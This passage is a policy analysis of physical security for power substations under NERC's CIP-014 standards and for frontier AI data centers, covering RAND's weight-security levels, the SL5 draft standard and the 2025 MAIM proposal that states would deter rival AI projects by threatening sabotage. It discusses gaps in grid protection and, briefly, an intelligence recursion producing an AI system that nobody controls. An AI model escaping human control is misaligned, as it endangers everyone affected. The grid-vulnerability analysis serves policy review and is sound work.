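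The utilities also argue that confidentiality makes companies more willing to report their own mistakes, a point that Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner of Metcalf, made to Utility Dive. One of the two detailed CIP-014 cases began with such a report, which gives the argument some support. It also makes sense to hide which substation has a defective plan, particularly before the owner has fixed it. But neither reason justifies hiding annual totals. Those totals would help Congress and the public judge whether the standard was working, and an attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing that ten unnamed owners had inadequate plans. A security standard for data centers would raise the same problem, and its drafters could decide in advance which statistics to publish.

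So few citations might mean that nearly everyone complied, or that auditors weren't checking closely. The early worksheet makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

### Substations outside the rule

Even perfect enforcement of CIP-014 would not have helped Moore County. After the attack, some critics wanted the standard to cover more sites. In May 2023 the Secure-the-Grid Coalition asked FERC to order stronger criteria for identifying critical infrastructure and to give NERC no more than 90 days to write them, the same deadline FERC had set in 2014.

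Five utility associations opposed the request in Joint Trade Associations' *Joint Protest* (2023). They accepted that attacks had increased but argued that a list of recent incidents did not show anything wrong with the standard, and that most of the incidents had not led to long outages. Owners already had to consider threat warnings from the government, and the associations doubted that a utility could work out attackers' intentions by itself. They also cited a study that FERC had ordered after Moore County, in which NERC concluded that the criteria were already broad enough. They added that an order would be premature because FERC and NERC were about to hold a conference on the subject.

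FERC rejected the request, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*, a page of news summaries about the standard. The associations were right that the incidents did not support this particular change. The coalition had asked for better ways to find sites whose loss could cause cascading, separation or instability, and Moore County's substations would not have qualified under those either.

The associations' argument was weaker when they quoted NERC's statement that no current studies showed that broader criteria would identify more critical substations. NERC had also proposed using the conference to decide which types of substation to study and what data the studies would need. If the studies had not been done, their absence was little evidence for or against broader criteria.

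State regulators and utilities make the decision for distribution substations. CISA advises owners to start with the substations whose loss would most affect the facilities they serve, even if other sites are easier to attack. Under that advice, a substation serving a hospital or a water plant would be a high priority, even though losing it would barely affect the grid as a whole.

### Owners with few or no critical substations

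A large substation can meet CIP-014's screening criteria and still receive no protection under the standard if its owner concludes from a study that losing it would not destabilize the grid. That conclusion may be correct, but it depends on modeling choices that the standard left largely to the owner.

A study can miss the combined importance of neighboring substations. Suppose one substation has two 345 kV lines to two other stations, and another across the road, with a different owner, has one 345 kV line to a third. They score 2,600 and 1,300 points, so neither meets the screen's requirements of more than 3,000 points and three connections. Together they have 3,900 points and three connections, and a single attack could disable both. A ReliabilityFirst consultant advised owners of such sites to assess them jointly and treat them as covered if they met the criteria together, but he described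 this advice as nonbinding.

NERC later proposed to clarify how owners should treat substations that are adjacent or within sight of each other, and some utilities objected. In NERC's *Comments Received* (2023), Tacoma Power disputed the claim that the proposed changes would cost little and said this clarification would be expensive. Owners would presumably have to share sensitive information and model more combinations of substations, and some might then have more sites to protect.

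A short list can reflect a resilient grid rather than a bad study. At the conference Hale covered, PJM's head of transmission planning said that PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, was trying to reduce the number of critical substations in its area. If operators can quickly reroute power after losing a substation, the loss no longer threatens the wider grid. An Energy Department official there said the goal was to have fewer critical sites, because such a grid can better withstand all kinds of incidents.

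An owner may therefore report no critical substations because its network is robust or because it used generous assumptions. Only someone who can examine the model and rerun it with different assumptions can tell the difference, which is why the 2021 guide for auditors mattered.

### Plans without proof

Where owners did have to protect a substation, the standard required them to have a plan and carry it out, but not to show that the protection would work. Mabee complained that no regulator ever determined whether a plan was effective, which was closer to the truth than his claim that only another utility had to review it. The standard allowed several other kinds of reviewer. In the western case, the auditors found a serious fault by comparing the company's list of threats with its list of measures, which did not match. That check is useful, but a plan can have a measure for every threat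 and still fail against a competent attacker.

Results in the field don't settle the matter either, because a critical substation that goes ten years without an attack may have deterred someone, or nobody may have tried. In a 2018 report that questioned in its title whether the grid was any more secure, the Congressional Research Service said security risks had become an even greater concern for the industry since FERC approved the standard. Exercises with people playing the attackers would give better evidence, as would measuring how long an intruder takes to reach a transformer and how long the police take to arrive. CISA recommends regular drills and a record of police response times for each substation, but CIP-014 required neither.

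Some protection may be counterproductive. Tracy McCrory, a vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority, told the 2023 conference about a substation where the utility "went all-out." Hale reported that the cost was "unbelievable" and that she felt the site had become more vulnerable because it now "looks like a target." An engineer at the same event described substations inside buildings that resemble old warehouses. McCrory's worry is plausible if an attacker chooses a site by driving past it, but less so if the attacker already knows which substations matter.

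### Walls or spare parts

Utilities object to protecting every substation mainly because customers would pay for it and get less than they would from spending on spare equipment and faster repairs. There are over 79,000 transmission substations, according to CISA, more than the 55,000 usually cited after Metcalf. At an assumed $1 million each, protecting them all would cost $79 billion, before counting guards, maintenance or any distribution substations. The 2021 infrastructure law set aside $62 billion over five years for improving the whole grid, according to an official whom Hale cites.

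A wall helps only if someone attacks that particular substation. A spare transformer can go to whichever site needs it, and is just as useful after a storm, a fire or an ordinary breakdown. Extra lines and switches also help in all of these cases. Attackers hit so few of the country's substations in a year that the utilities are surely right that building the same defenses everywhere would be wasteful.

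Their argument works best for small substations like those in Moore County, where Duke finished its repairs in four days. Even there, one person died before the power came back, so a utility that relies on fast repair also needs a way to help customers with medical equipment at home. The argument is much weaker for the largest transmission substations, because few owners have a suitable spare transformer and a coordinated attack could destroy more transformers than the industry has in reserve. At those sites, preventing the damage may well be cheaper than waiting for new equipment.

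State regulators decide what utilities can charge customers for. Kent Chandler, who chaired Kentucky's utility commission, told the conference that regulators sometimes approve a cheaper project because it raises rates less, even when a more expensive one would achieve more for the money. He wanted utilities to show that they had considered alternatives, including improvements to local distribution. Panelists at the conference opposed mandatory minimum protections for critical facilities, according to RTO Insider.

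## The review of the standard and its 2026 replacement

On December 15, 2022, twelve days after the Moore County attack, FERC ordered NERC to study whether CIP-014 was working and to report within 120 days. In FERC's *Item E-27* (2022), a news release about the order, Chairman Richard Glick cited the growing number of reported attacks on infrastructure. After Metcalf, FERC had ordered a new rule rather than a study. The rule that eventually followed the 2022 order takes effect in October 2028.

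### Three questions for NERC

FERC asked whether the standard's criteria covered enough substations, whether the risk assessment was adequate, and whether every substation and primary control center in the bulk power system should have some minimum protection.

FERC's most specific doubts were about the risk assessment. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Directs NERC to Present Security Report in Response to Physical Attacks* (2023) explains, the standard's only instruction for the assessment was that owners design it to identify the substations whose loss could destabilize the grid. FERC wanted to know whether further rules, such as a mandatory stability analysis, would make owners' results more consistent.

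NERC seems to have decided early against widening the standard's coverage. Before NERC published its review, a senior official told a power producers' association that it would not support extending the standard to all major grid assets, according to RTO Insider's *RD23-2*. The review, published in April 2023, found the existing criteria broad enough. That may well be right for the question FERC asked, because the screen already includes many substations that turn out not to be critical, and a wider one might mostly produce more studies with the same result.

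NERC was much more critical of the risk assessments. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, says that owners used inconsistent methods and that some did not provide adequate studies or justify their choices. Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), by the consultant Patrick Miller, reports that NERC blamed the requirement's lack of detail. In 2014 NERC had defended that lack of detail, saying that networks differed too much for a single method.

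NERC also rejected a minimum level of protection. It argued that a fixed baseline would not account for a design basis threat process and would fail against a sophisticated or coordinated attack. It preferred to combine security measures with resilience measures, such as spare equipment and readiness to respond.

This argument is not very convincing. A minimum doesn't stop an owner from building something stronger, and many of the recorded incidents involve vandals and thieves, whom modest protection might stop. The reference to a design basis threat is also odd, because CIP-014 doesn't have one.

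Cost is a better objection, at least to protecting every substation. But a minimum level of protection at only the 200 or so critical substations would cost $200 million at the $1 million per site assumed earlier, or $2 billion at ten times that price. FERC had not asked about this cheaper option.

### The August 2023 conference

NERC's report recommended a conference, and the staffs of FERC and NERC held one on August 10, 2023. According to FERC, the first part covered the effectiveness of the standard and the second covered solutions beyond the standard. The panelists who opposed mandatory minimums agreed with what NERC had already told FERC.

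Hale reported that Ken Seiler, PJM's head of transmission planning, thought somebody had to translate threats into specific equipment losses that planners could study before deciding what to protect. Otherwise, Seiler said, "we're kind of just shooting in the dark." Eric Rollison of the Energy Department described the likely attackers as lone offenders and small groups with a range of ideologies.

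Together, these remarks come close to describing a design basis threat. The government would say which attackers to expect, and planners would work out what they could disable. The replacement standard doesn't include this step.

The conference had little chance of widening the rewrite. On June 21, seven weeks earlier, NERC's standards committee had approved a project request for public comment, and the project covered only the risk assessment.

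### Five ballots

The drafting team formed in November 2023 and hoped to reach NERC's board by the end of 2024. A NERC standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. In the first ballot, which closed in July 2024, the draft received 11.67 percent approval, compared with 82 percent in the first ballot on the original standard in 2014. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) reports that approval rose slowly to 47 percent in late 2024, 57 percent in mid-2025 and 79 percent in May 2026. The draft received 80 percent in the final ballot in June 2026.

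The 2014 draft was probably easier to support because it let owners choose their method. The new draft took away much of that freedom and added work. Some commenters wanted to keep the 60-month interval between assessments for owners with no critical substations, rather than shorten it to 36 months, and complained about having to pay outside verifiers more often. The drafters kept the 36-month interval because they had been assigned to correct mismatches between how often owners did the assessment, the period it covered and the grid models they used.

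NERC's board adopted CIP-014-4 on June 17, 2026, and on July 16 NERC asked FERC to approve it. Nobody protested, not even the critics who had wanted wider coverage in 2023. FERC approved the standard on September 10 in docket RD26-9-000.

### The new risk assessment

CIP-014-4 has ten requirements, compared with six in CIP-014-3, the version it replaces. The first five cover the risk assessment, which was a single requirement in CIP-014-3.

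R1 requires owners to list the substations that meet the screening criteria at least once every 36 months. R2 adds any high-voltage substations close to those on the list. R3 requires a written method for the risk assessment. R4 requires the owners of a shared substation to agree on who does what and document it. R5 requires owners to carry out the assessment, also every 36 months, and to identify the control center that operates each critical substation.

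R3 makes the biggest difference, because an owner now has to run both steady-state and dynamic simulations. A steady-state simulation calculates how power would flow once the grid had settled without the substation, and whether any remaining line would be overloaded. A dynamic simulation follows the first seconds after a fault, such as a short circuit. During the fault, nearby generators cannot send out all their power, but their turbines keep driving them, so they speed up. If this lasts too long, they fall out of step with the rest of the interconnection and have to disconnect. A grid that passes the steady-state test can therefore still fail the dynamic one, because it may never settle.

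NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), the third of four drafts, required owners to run each type of simulation twice, once at peak demand and once at lower demand. This would prevent an owner from studying only a low-demand night, like that of the Metcalf attack, and concluding that losing a substation would be harmless. The draft also required pessimistic assumptions about how quickly equipment would isolate the fault.

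Several commenters wanted every study to use a three-phase fault, which affects all three conductors of a power line. The drafters agreed that this is usually the most severe kind of fault, but said that others could be worse in some situations. They therefore let owners choose the fault if they justify the choice.

Owners also decide how much damage is too much. The 2025 draft required each owner to write down the losses of generation and demand it would consider unacceptable, but did not set a limit for all owners. Two owners could still reach different conclusions about similar substations, though an auditor can now compare their thresholds and ask for the reasons for them.

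### Substations within 1,500 feet

R2 covers substations so close together that one attack could disable both. It applies when the nearest points of their fences are within 1,500 feet (457 meters) of each other. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2025) bases this distance on guidelines that considered various plausible attacks.

Suppose a substation scores 3,300 points on the screen and the grid could survive its loss. A smaller one across the road scores 1,300. The old standard required no further analysis from the larger substation's owner, but the new one requires that owner to simulate faults at both substations, even if another company owns the smaller one.

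However, the rule applies only when at least one of the substations passes the screen. It therefore does not cover the earlier example of two neighbors that score 2,600 and 1,300 points, although together they meet the criteria. The advice to assess such pairs jointly is still useful, but the new standard does not require it.

It is also unclear who has to protect a nearby substation whose loss would be dangerous in combination with the loss of a critical substation. The 2025 draft required an owner to notify the operator of the critical substation's control center, but not the owner of the nearby substation. The nearby substation's owner may not have to write a security plan. This would be strange if the study showed that the two sites were dangerous only together, although protecting one of them might be enough to prevent the combined loss.

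### What owners still have to do

The last five requirements, R6 to R10, largely repeat R2 to R6 of the old standard. The new R6 requires outside verification of the risk assessment, and R7 requires notice to a separate control center operator. R8 covers the threat evaluation, R9 the security plan, and R10 the outside review of both. IESO describes these duties as substantively unchanged.

| | CIP-014-3 | CIP-014-4 |
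|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Substations at 500 kV or more, those at 200 to 499 kV that pass the points test, and some important to operating limits or nuclear plants | Same criteria, but the study also includes neighbors within 1,500 feet |
| Method of study | Largely the owner's choice | Written method, with steady-state and dynamic simulations |
| Outside checks | One check of the risk assessment and another of the threat evaluation and plan; owners can reject advice with reasons | Same |
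| Required protection | A security plan based on the threats the owner identifies, with no minimum | Same |
| Deadlines | New assessment every 30 months, or every 60 if the last one found no critical substations | New assessment every 36 months for all owners; first compliance date October 1, 2028 |

FERC (2026) said in its summary of the approval order that the new version tightens assessment timelines, clarifies which substations are covered and improves verification and oversight. The claim about timelines is only partly true. Over fifteen years, an owner with no critical substations will do five assessments instead of three, but an owner with at least one will do five instead of six. The 2025 draft also let owners skip a new study of a substation already found to be critical, as long as they kept protecting it. That seems sensible, since repeating the study would cost money without adding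 protection.

Studying substations whose loss was judged harmless more often is useful because the grid around them changes. A new power plant or large data center can make a substation more important than it was five years earlier. The outside checks may also improve, even though the rules for them stay the same, because a verifier can compare the owner's work with a written method.

### The remaining gaps

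The rewrite mainly fixes one of the problems found under the first standard, poor risk assessments. An owner can no longer use a crude study to justify a short list of critical substations, and an auditor who finds no dynamic simulation can cite a clear violation.

The rewrite does much less about coordinated attacks. Owners still study the loss of one substation at a time, except for substations close to each other. Studying every combination would be impractical, since just 200 substations form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. But regional planners, who can see more of the grid than any one owner, could test a limited number of plausible combinations. The rewrite leaves this testing voluntary.

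Owners still don't have to show that their security plans would work. An owner could greatly improve its study, find a critical substation it had missed, and keep the same fence around it, provided it could justify the decision. The drafters could hardly have fixed this on their own, because their project covered only the risk assessment.

The rewrite also would not have prevented the Moore County outage, because the standard still does not cover local distribution substations. Soon after the attack, some officials and members of Congress asked whether the states or the federal government should do more, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

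### From attack to deadline

FERC approved the first standard about one year and seven months after the Metcalf attack, and the standard took effect about two and a half years after Metcalf. The replacement was approved three years and nine months after the Moore County attack, and its deadline of October 1, 2028 is almost five years and ten months after Moore County.

NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025) allowed owners 24 months to work out which substations qualify, write their methods, do the studies and hire verifiers. CIP-014-3 stays in force during that time. The actual improvements could come later, as under the first standard.

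Most of the delay came earlier, while NERC was writing the standard. In 2014 NERC took less than 90 days because FERC had ordered a rule and set a deadline. The 2022 order set a deadline only for the study. NERC's board papers list no FERC directives for the rewrite, which took about three years from the project request to adoption.

At the same meeting, the board adopted CIP-015-2, a cybersecurity standard that took eleven months from project acceptance to board adoption. FERC had ordered the changes in June 2025 and given NERC twelve months from the date the order took effect. The deadline cannot explain the whole difference in speed, because the change was narrower and won 84 percent in its first ballot. Still, a third standard at that meeting, on reporting the sudden loss of solar and similar generation, had no directive and also took about three years.

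Other people had noticed that the process was slow. In late 2022 Glick, who was about to leave FERC, said Congress should give the agency more authority to deal with physical threats in an emergency. In February 2026 NERC accepted a task force's proposals for a faster process, and it plans to bring the necessary rule changes to its board in spring 2027.

The slow pace would be a bigger problem for AI data centers. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer could build nearly three in a row between the Moore County attack and the new deadline.

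## Security plans for frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2026

While NERC was rewriting its substation standard, AI developers were making security plans, mainly to prevent theft. Much of this planning started from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024).

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and in the largest models they fill terabytes of storage. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and without paying for training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

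### Five levels, five attackers

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. This makes them closer to a design basis threat than anything in CIP-014. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Storage mainly with ordinary cloud providers, which have guards |
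| SL2 | A capable professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Guarded data centers, entry only with authorization, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Two locked or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | About 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Guards and electronic systems on every route, no entry for one or two people without further approval, no phones nearby |
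| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times, nobody alone with the system, regular inspection of every device |

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest security levels (SLs) and disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard.

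RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights. It acknowledges that a model's integrity (whether anyone has tampered with it) and availability (whether it keeps working) also matter, but leaves them for others to study. This was a reasonable choice for a first report, since a developer can't undo the theft of a model the way it can restore power after an outage.

RAND's 38 methods of attack include violence as a way to reach model weights. Its examples include a robbery at a Chicago data center, where intruders overpowered a guard and took servers, and soldiers entering data centers during Myanmar's 2021 coup. RAND also suggested that foreign militaries might attack frontier models if they became important enough to national security. But none of RAND's five security levels includes spare transformers or backup cooling.

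The SL ranking of attackers fits sabotage poorly. Stealing model weights from a well-defended site takes rare skills and a lot of money, whereas the Metcalf attackers needed little more than rifles. A site could keep out the 100 specialists assumed at SL4 and still lose power in an attack by a group with a budget closer to that of SL2.

### The first draft of an SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something a company could build by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the work covers physical and insider threats as well as hacking and supply chains. The first draft of its standard came out in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working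 for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft adds integrity and availability to the goals, so in principle it covers an attack that only stops the work. Most of its physical rules still deal with spies. Rooms that hold protected models follow US rules for classified material, with interlocking doors at each entrance, shielding against stray radio signals and no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present, and they must escort everyone else.

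The building rules that apply depend on whether a company is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys or also about other threats, including sabotage. The draft's chapter on facilities does not list the two sets of rules separately. Its controls for physical and environmental protection cover unescorted access, entrances and electronic emissions. How to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that protected areas share is still an open question. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on items that take years to arrange and expect to add most of the controls in existing government standards, so later versions of the draft may cover keeping a site running in more detail.

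Someone has to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its protected material. This rule would already help against saboteurs. CIP-014 has no such time limit.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the five levels to research ideas, also lists construction among the measures that take a long time. It advises developers that may need the top levels to start planning buildings and staff vetting now. Adding protection against sabotage to those plans would presumably be cheaper than rebuilding later.

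### Where protection against theft also stops sabotage

A second locked door delays anyone trying to reach the machines, whether to copy a model or destroy the racks. Sweeps, entry logs and a ban on working alone help against both. From SL3 upward, RAND also recommends that testers try to get into the building, which would provide the kind of evidence that CIP-014 never required.

Vetting employees helps protect against both theft and sabotage by insiders. RAND's experts thought that a well-resourced criminal group that tried to bribe an insider at a typical technology company would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting closer to the model weights. SL3 therefore includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights go through a program comparable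 to the one for US personnel who work with nuclear weapons.

RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy a model's weights, but a technician who services the pumps may be able to stop the cooling without access to any model. RAND also wants developers to check their air-conditioning suppliers, but mainly because hackers have used such equipment to get into networks. To guard against sabotage, a developer would have to extend its strictest vetting to electrical and mechanical staff, including contractors. At a site still under construction, that could be a very large number of people.

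A thief needs to reach the servers, the network or someone with access, but a saboteur may need to reach only the transformers and cooling equipment outside, which interlocking doors and shielded rooms do not protect.

### Where the two goals conflict

Protection against sabotage and protection against theft conflict most clearly over backups. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank report, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places and, from SL3 upward, requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy.

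At SL5, the limits on moving data make backups harder still. RAND would let no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network, so sending out a model with 2 terabytes of weights would take 40 months. But RAND makes an exception for weights inside a special tamper-resistant device, and the SL5 draft allows large transfers on encrypted drives, so a developer could send a checkpoint to another site every week. Over a ninety-day run, that would take about thirteen approvals and deliveries. If the main site were destroyed, the developer would lose up to a week of computing, plus whatever was in transit. Daily copies would cut the loss to about a day but require ninety deliveries. Weekly copies seem a sensible compromise, unless losing a week of computing would be worse than the added risk of theft from daily deliveries.

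Encryption reduces the conflict because a stolen copy is useless without the key, but the key must then survive too. At SL5, RAND rules out any system for recovering lost keys, since a thief could exploit it. If a fire destroyed the main site and the only key, no one could decrypt the copies elsewhere.

The conflict between limiting damage from sabotage and preventing theft is harder to avoid for inference. Spreading an inference fleet over ten sites helps it survive an attack but gives thieves ten possible targets. Training has a similar problem. The SL5 draft keeps each group of machines with direct access to protected weights inside a single facility, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. The rule could push developers toward bigger single campuses, which are the most attractive targets for sabotage.

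Strict security can also slow repairs. RAND's SL5 prioritizes keeping the weights secret over keeping systems available, so staff cannot connect an outside device to an isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Outside repair crews would need constant escorts in protected rooms. The escort requirement matters less for a broken transformer, which is normally outdoors.

### Sabotage in other plans

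*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee 2025), a report for the think tank New America, divides the security of AI data centers into six layers: hardware, networks and storage, models and data, software, physical access, and geopolitics. Each layer needs technical measures, company policies and government action. The framework is mostly about hacking, and its physical layer deals with insiders and with infiltrators who come to steal data. Lee does raise the possibility of sabotage before a site opens, because Chinese manufacturers could build hidden access into the electrical equipment they supply.

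She thinks the technical requirements are generally well known and the main problem is getting companies to meet them. This is fair for theft, at least up to SL4, but much less so for sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists protection from covert and overt sabotage by states among its open research questions, separately from weight security, and mentions a data center in a bunker as one possibility. States had reason to take the question seriously by then, since the 2025 proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relied on threats to sabotage rival projects.

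Lee suggests offering tax breaks or federal land to operators that accept strong security requirements. President Biden set a similar condition in January 2025, when he signed an order requiring companies that wanted to build AI data centers on federal land to submit security proposals. President Trump revoked the order that July.

Rough (2025) gave physical attack more attention in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*. Rough, a cloud engineer, argued that nobody had designed data centers to withstand sabotage or rivalry between great powers. He wanted the government to require computing capacity in widely separated places and local power supplies that could keep running when the grid failed. This would make sabotage less damaging, but it would also create more sites to guard against theft.

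### What developers have promised, and who can check

By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntary policies that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards. RAND observed that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. The 2025 versions were more detailed but still dealt mostly with theft. Anthropic's policy set a standard for protecting model weights from most attackers, though not from the most sophisticated state operations. Google DeepMind's framework recommended RAND's security levels for models with dangerous capabilities, but adopted the principles behind those levels rather than RAND's specific measures. A company could meet either commitment while leaving its transformers poorly protected against sabotage.

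Outsiders can read these policies but can do little to check whether a site complies. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She had to estimate because, as she noted, nobody states these levels publicly.

RAND's levels include outside testing, starting with a review by an accredited firm at SL2, but the results go to the company, which can keep them private. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. Under CIP-014, an auditor can at least inspect the evidence.

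Customers sometimes learn more than the public about an operator's security. British government guidance, NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, advises operators to give customers security details under a non-disclosure agreement. A large customer can then demand improvements, but the public cannot see what level of security the customer accepted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies report their physical and cyber protections to the government, which could tighten the requirements as models improve. Reporting to the government would keep sensitive details from the public, but the reports alone would not show that the protections worked.

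### Is ordinary data center security enough?

Commercial data centers already have fences, guards, cameras and controlled entrances. The British guidance says the process for securing a data center is the same as for any other sensitive site. RAND considers a standard cloud provider's guards sufficient for SL2. For the narrower problem of chip theft, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says existing fences and cameras are probably adequate if the countries involved monitor them jointly. In a survey described by AFCOM, a data center trade body, 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months, often by adding surveillance or vetting contractors more carefully.

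The Foundation for American Innovation found that the usual security standards were effective in the settings they were written for, but were not designed for AI training, where a single site holds so much of value. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could provide the isolated storage it wanted at SL4.

Commercial security also doesn't always work as planned. Operators told the Security Industry Association (2025) about facial recognition cameras mounted 18 feet up and perimeter systems that were not working when the data center opened. The association has a commercial interest in finding faults, but owners can check for these specific failures. They matter more at AI sites that open in stages while construction continues.

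Ordinary security is probably adequate against trespassers and thieves, and an inference fleet with spare capacity can tolerate some failures. But ordinary security is poorly suited to protecting a training campus from a state or organized group that wants to shut it down, because commercial operators have had little reason to prepare for such an attacker. Before the wars of 2026, the best argument against changing security was the lack of precedent for this kind of physical attack, which even Rough acknowledged.

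## The 2025 proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

Despite the lack of precedent, some writers expected states to attack AI data centers. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

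The idea of bombing data centers predates the 2025 proposal. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, called for an international moratorium. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought fear would lead states to make such threats even without a treaty.

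### Why a rival's lead could look like a threat to survival

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If only one state had it, that state could develop weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint, because nobody could enforce the promise once that state had superintelligence.

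A small lead could become a large one through what Hendrycks and his coauthors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A rival can tolerate that gap if progress is steady. But if recursion made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader would make five years of ordinary progress in six months.

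Recursion could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would endanger the leader's allies as well as its enemies. A rival therefore has reason to interfere whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that superintelligence would let one country dominate others, because the leader's advantage might stay small, China might steal the model, and nuclear forces might survive. These are good reasons for doubt, but MAIM requires only that a government fear domination enough to sabotage a rival's project.

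### From quiet interference to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues ordered the possible responses from least to most severe. Starting with the milder ones gives the other side time to back down. A state would first spy on the project and might then sabotage it covertly, so that the damage looked like an ordinary fault. It could then move to open cyberattacks, and after that to physical strikes on data centers or the power plants that supply them. The most severe response is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

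The 2025 proposal described deterrence through threats of sabotage as the default state of affairs, because frontier training needs huge sites that rivals can find and damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, added that security at most AI companies was lax, that the sites were too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version of the case for general readers in TIME, predicted that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would threaten sabotage if the United States came close to superintelligence.

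Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang denied that they were advocating attacks. They thought states would make these threats whether or not anyone recommended it, so it was sensible to make the threats less dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred prediction and advice. The difference matters because someone could expect states to make such threats and still want to prevent them.

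### Conditions for stability

The paper first recommends that rival governments tell each other roughly which AI projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond, so that a cyberattack does not come as a surprise and start a war.

Data centers should be built far from cities, so that an attack on one kills fewer people. Developers already have reason to build in such places because they need land and electricity. But distance limits the harm only if the attack hits the site itself. A strike on a power plant that also serves a nearby town would cut power to the town's homes and hospitals.

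States would also need to distinguish data centers used to pursue superintelligence from those used to answer customers' questions. This is difficult from outside because the same chips can do both. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore proposed inspections, with AI eventually doing some of the checking so that inspectors would not have to see everything themselves.

The proposal favors data centers secure enough to keep out terrorists but not states, because an impregnable site would let its owner race ahead without fear of sabotage, and a rival might attack before the site was finished. Delaney similarly concludes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that anyone who favors MAIM should not pursue the highest of RAND's security levels, which the SL5 Task Force is trying to reach.

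### Seeing the red line

MIRI tested MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, which is the act that would trigger a response. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others must be able to see it crossed, and both sides must know where it is. The next two are that the threatening state must be able and willing to act. The last two are that the penalty must exceed the gain and that the opponent must respond to incentives.

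MIRI considered the red line the weakest part of the proposal. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But companies hand over research to AI a little at a time, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Making a model better at programming in general also makes it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would find it even harder.

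In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) worried that Washington might notice China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and order sabotage. Washington might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. Arnold pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose efficient R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025. Spying could make matters worse, because the access a state uses to monitor its rival also helps it copy the rival's work.

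Hendrycks and Khoja replied that red lines need not be precise. They noted that no rival had taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States had never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. Rivals can therefore hold back even when threats are vague, though it is hard to know why they did in this case.

They also expected a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas MIRI feared it could move too quickly for anyone to respond. Over a year, spies would have a reasonable chance of noticing and governments would have time to confer, but if the recursion took three weeks, a government would have to act on its first alarming report.

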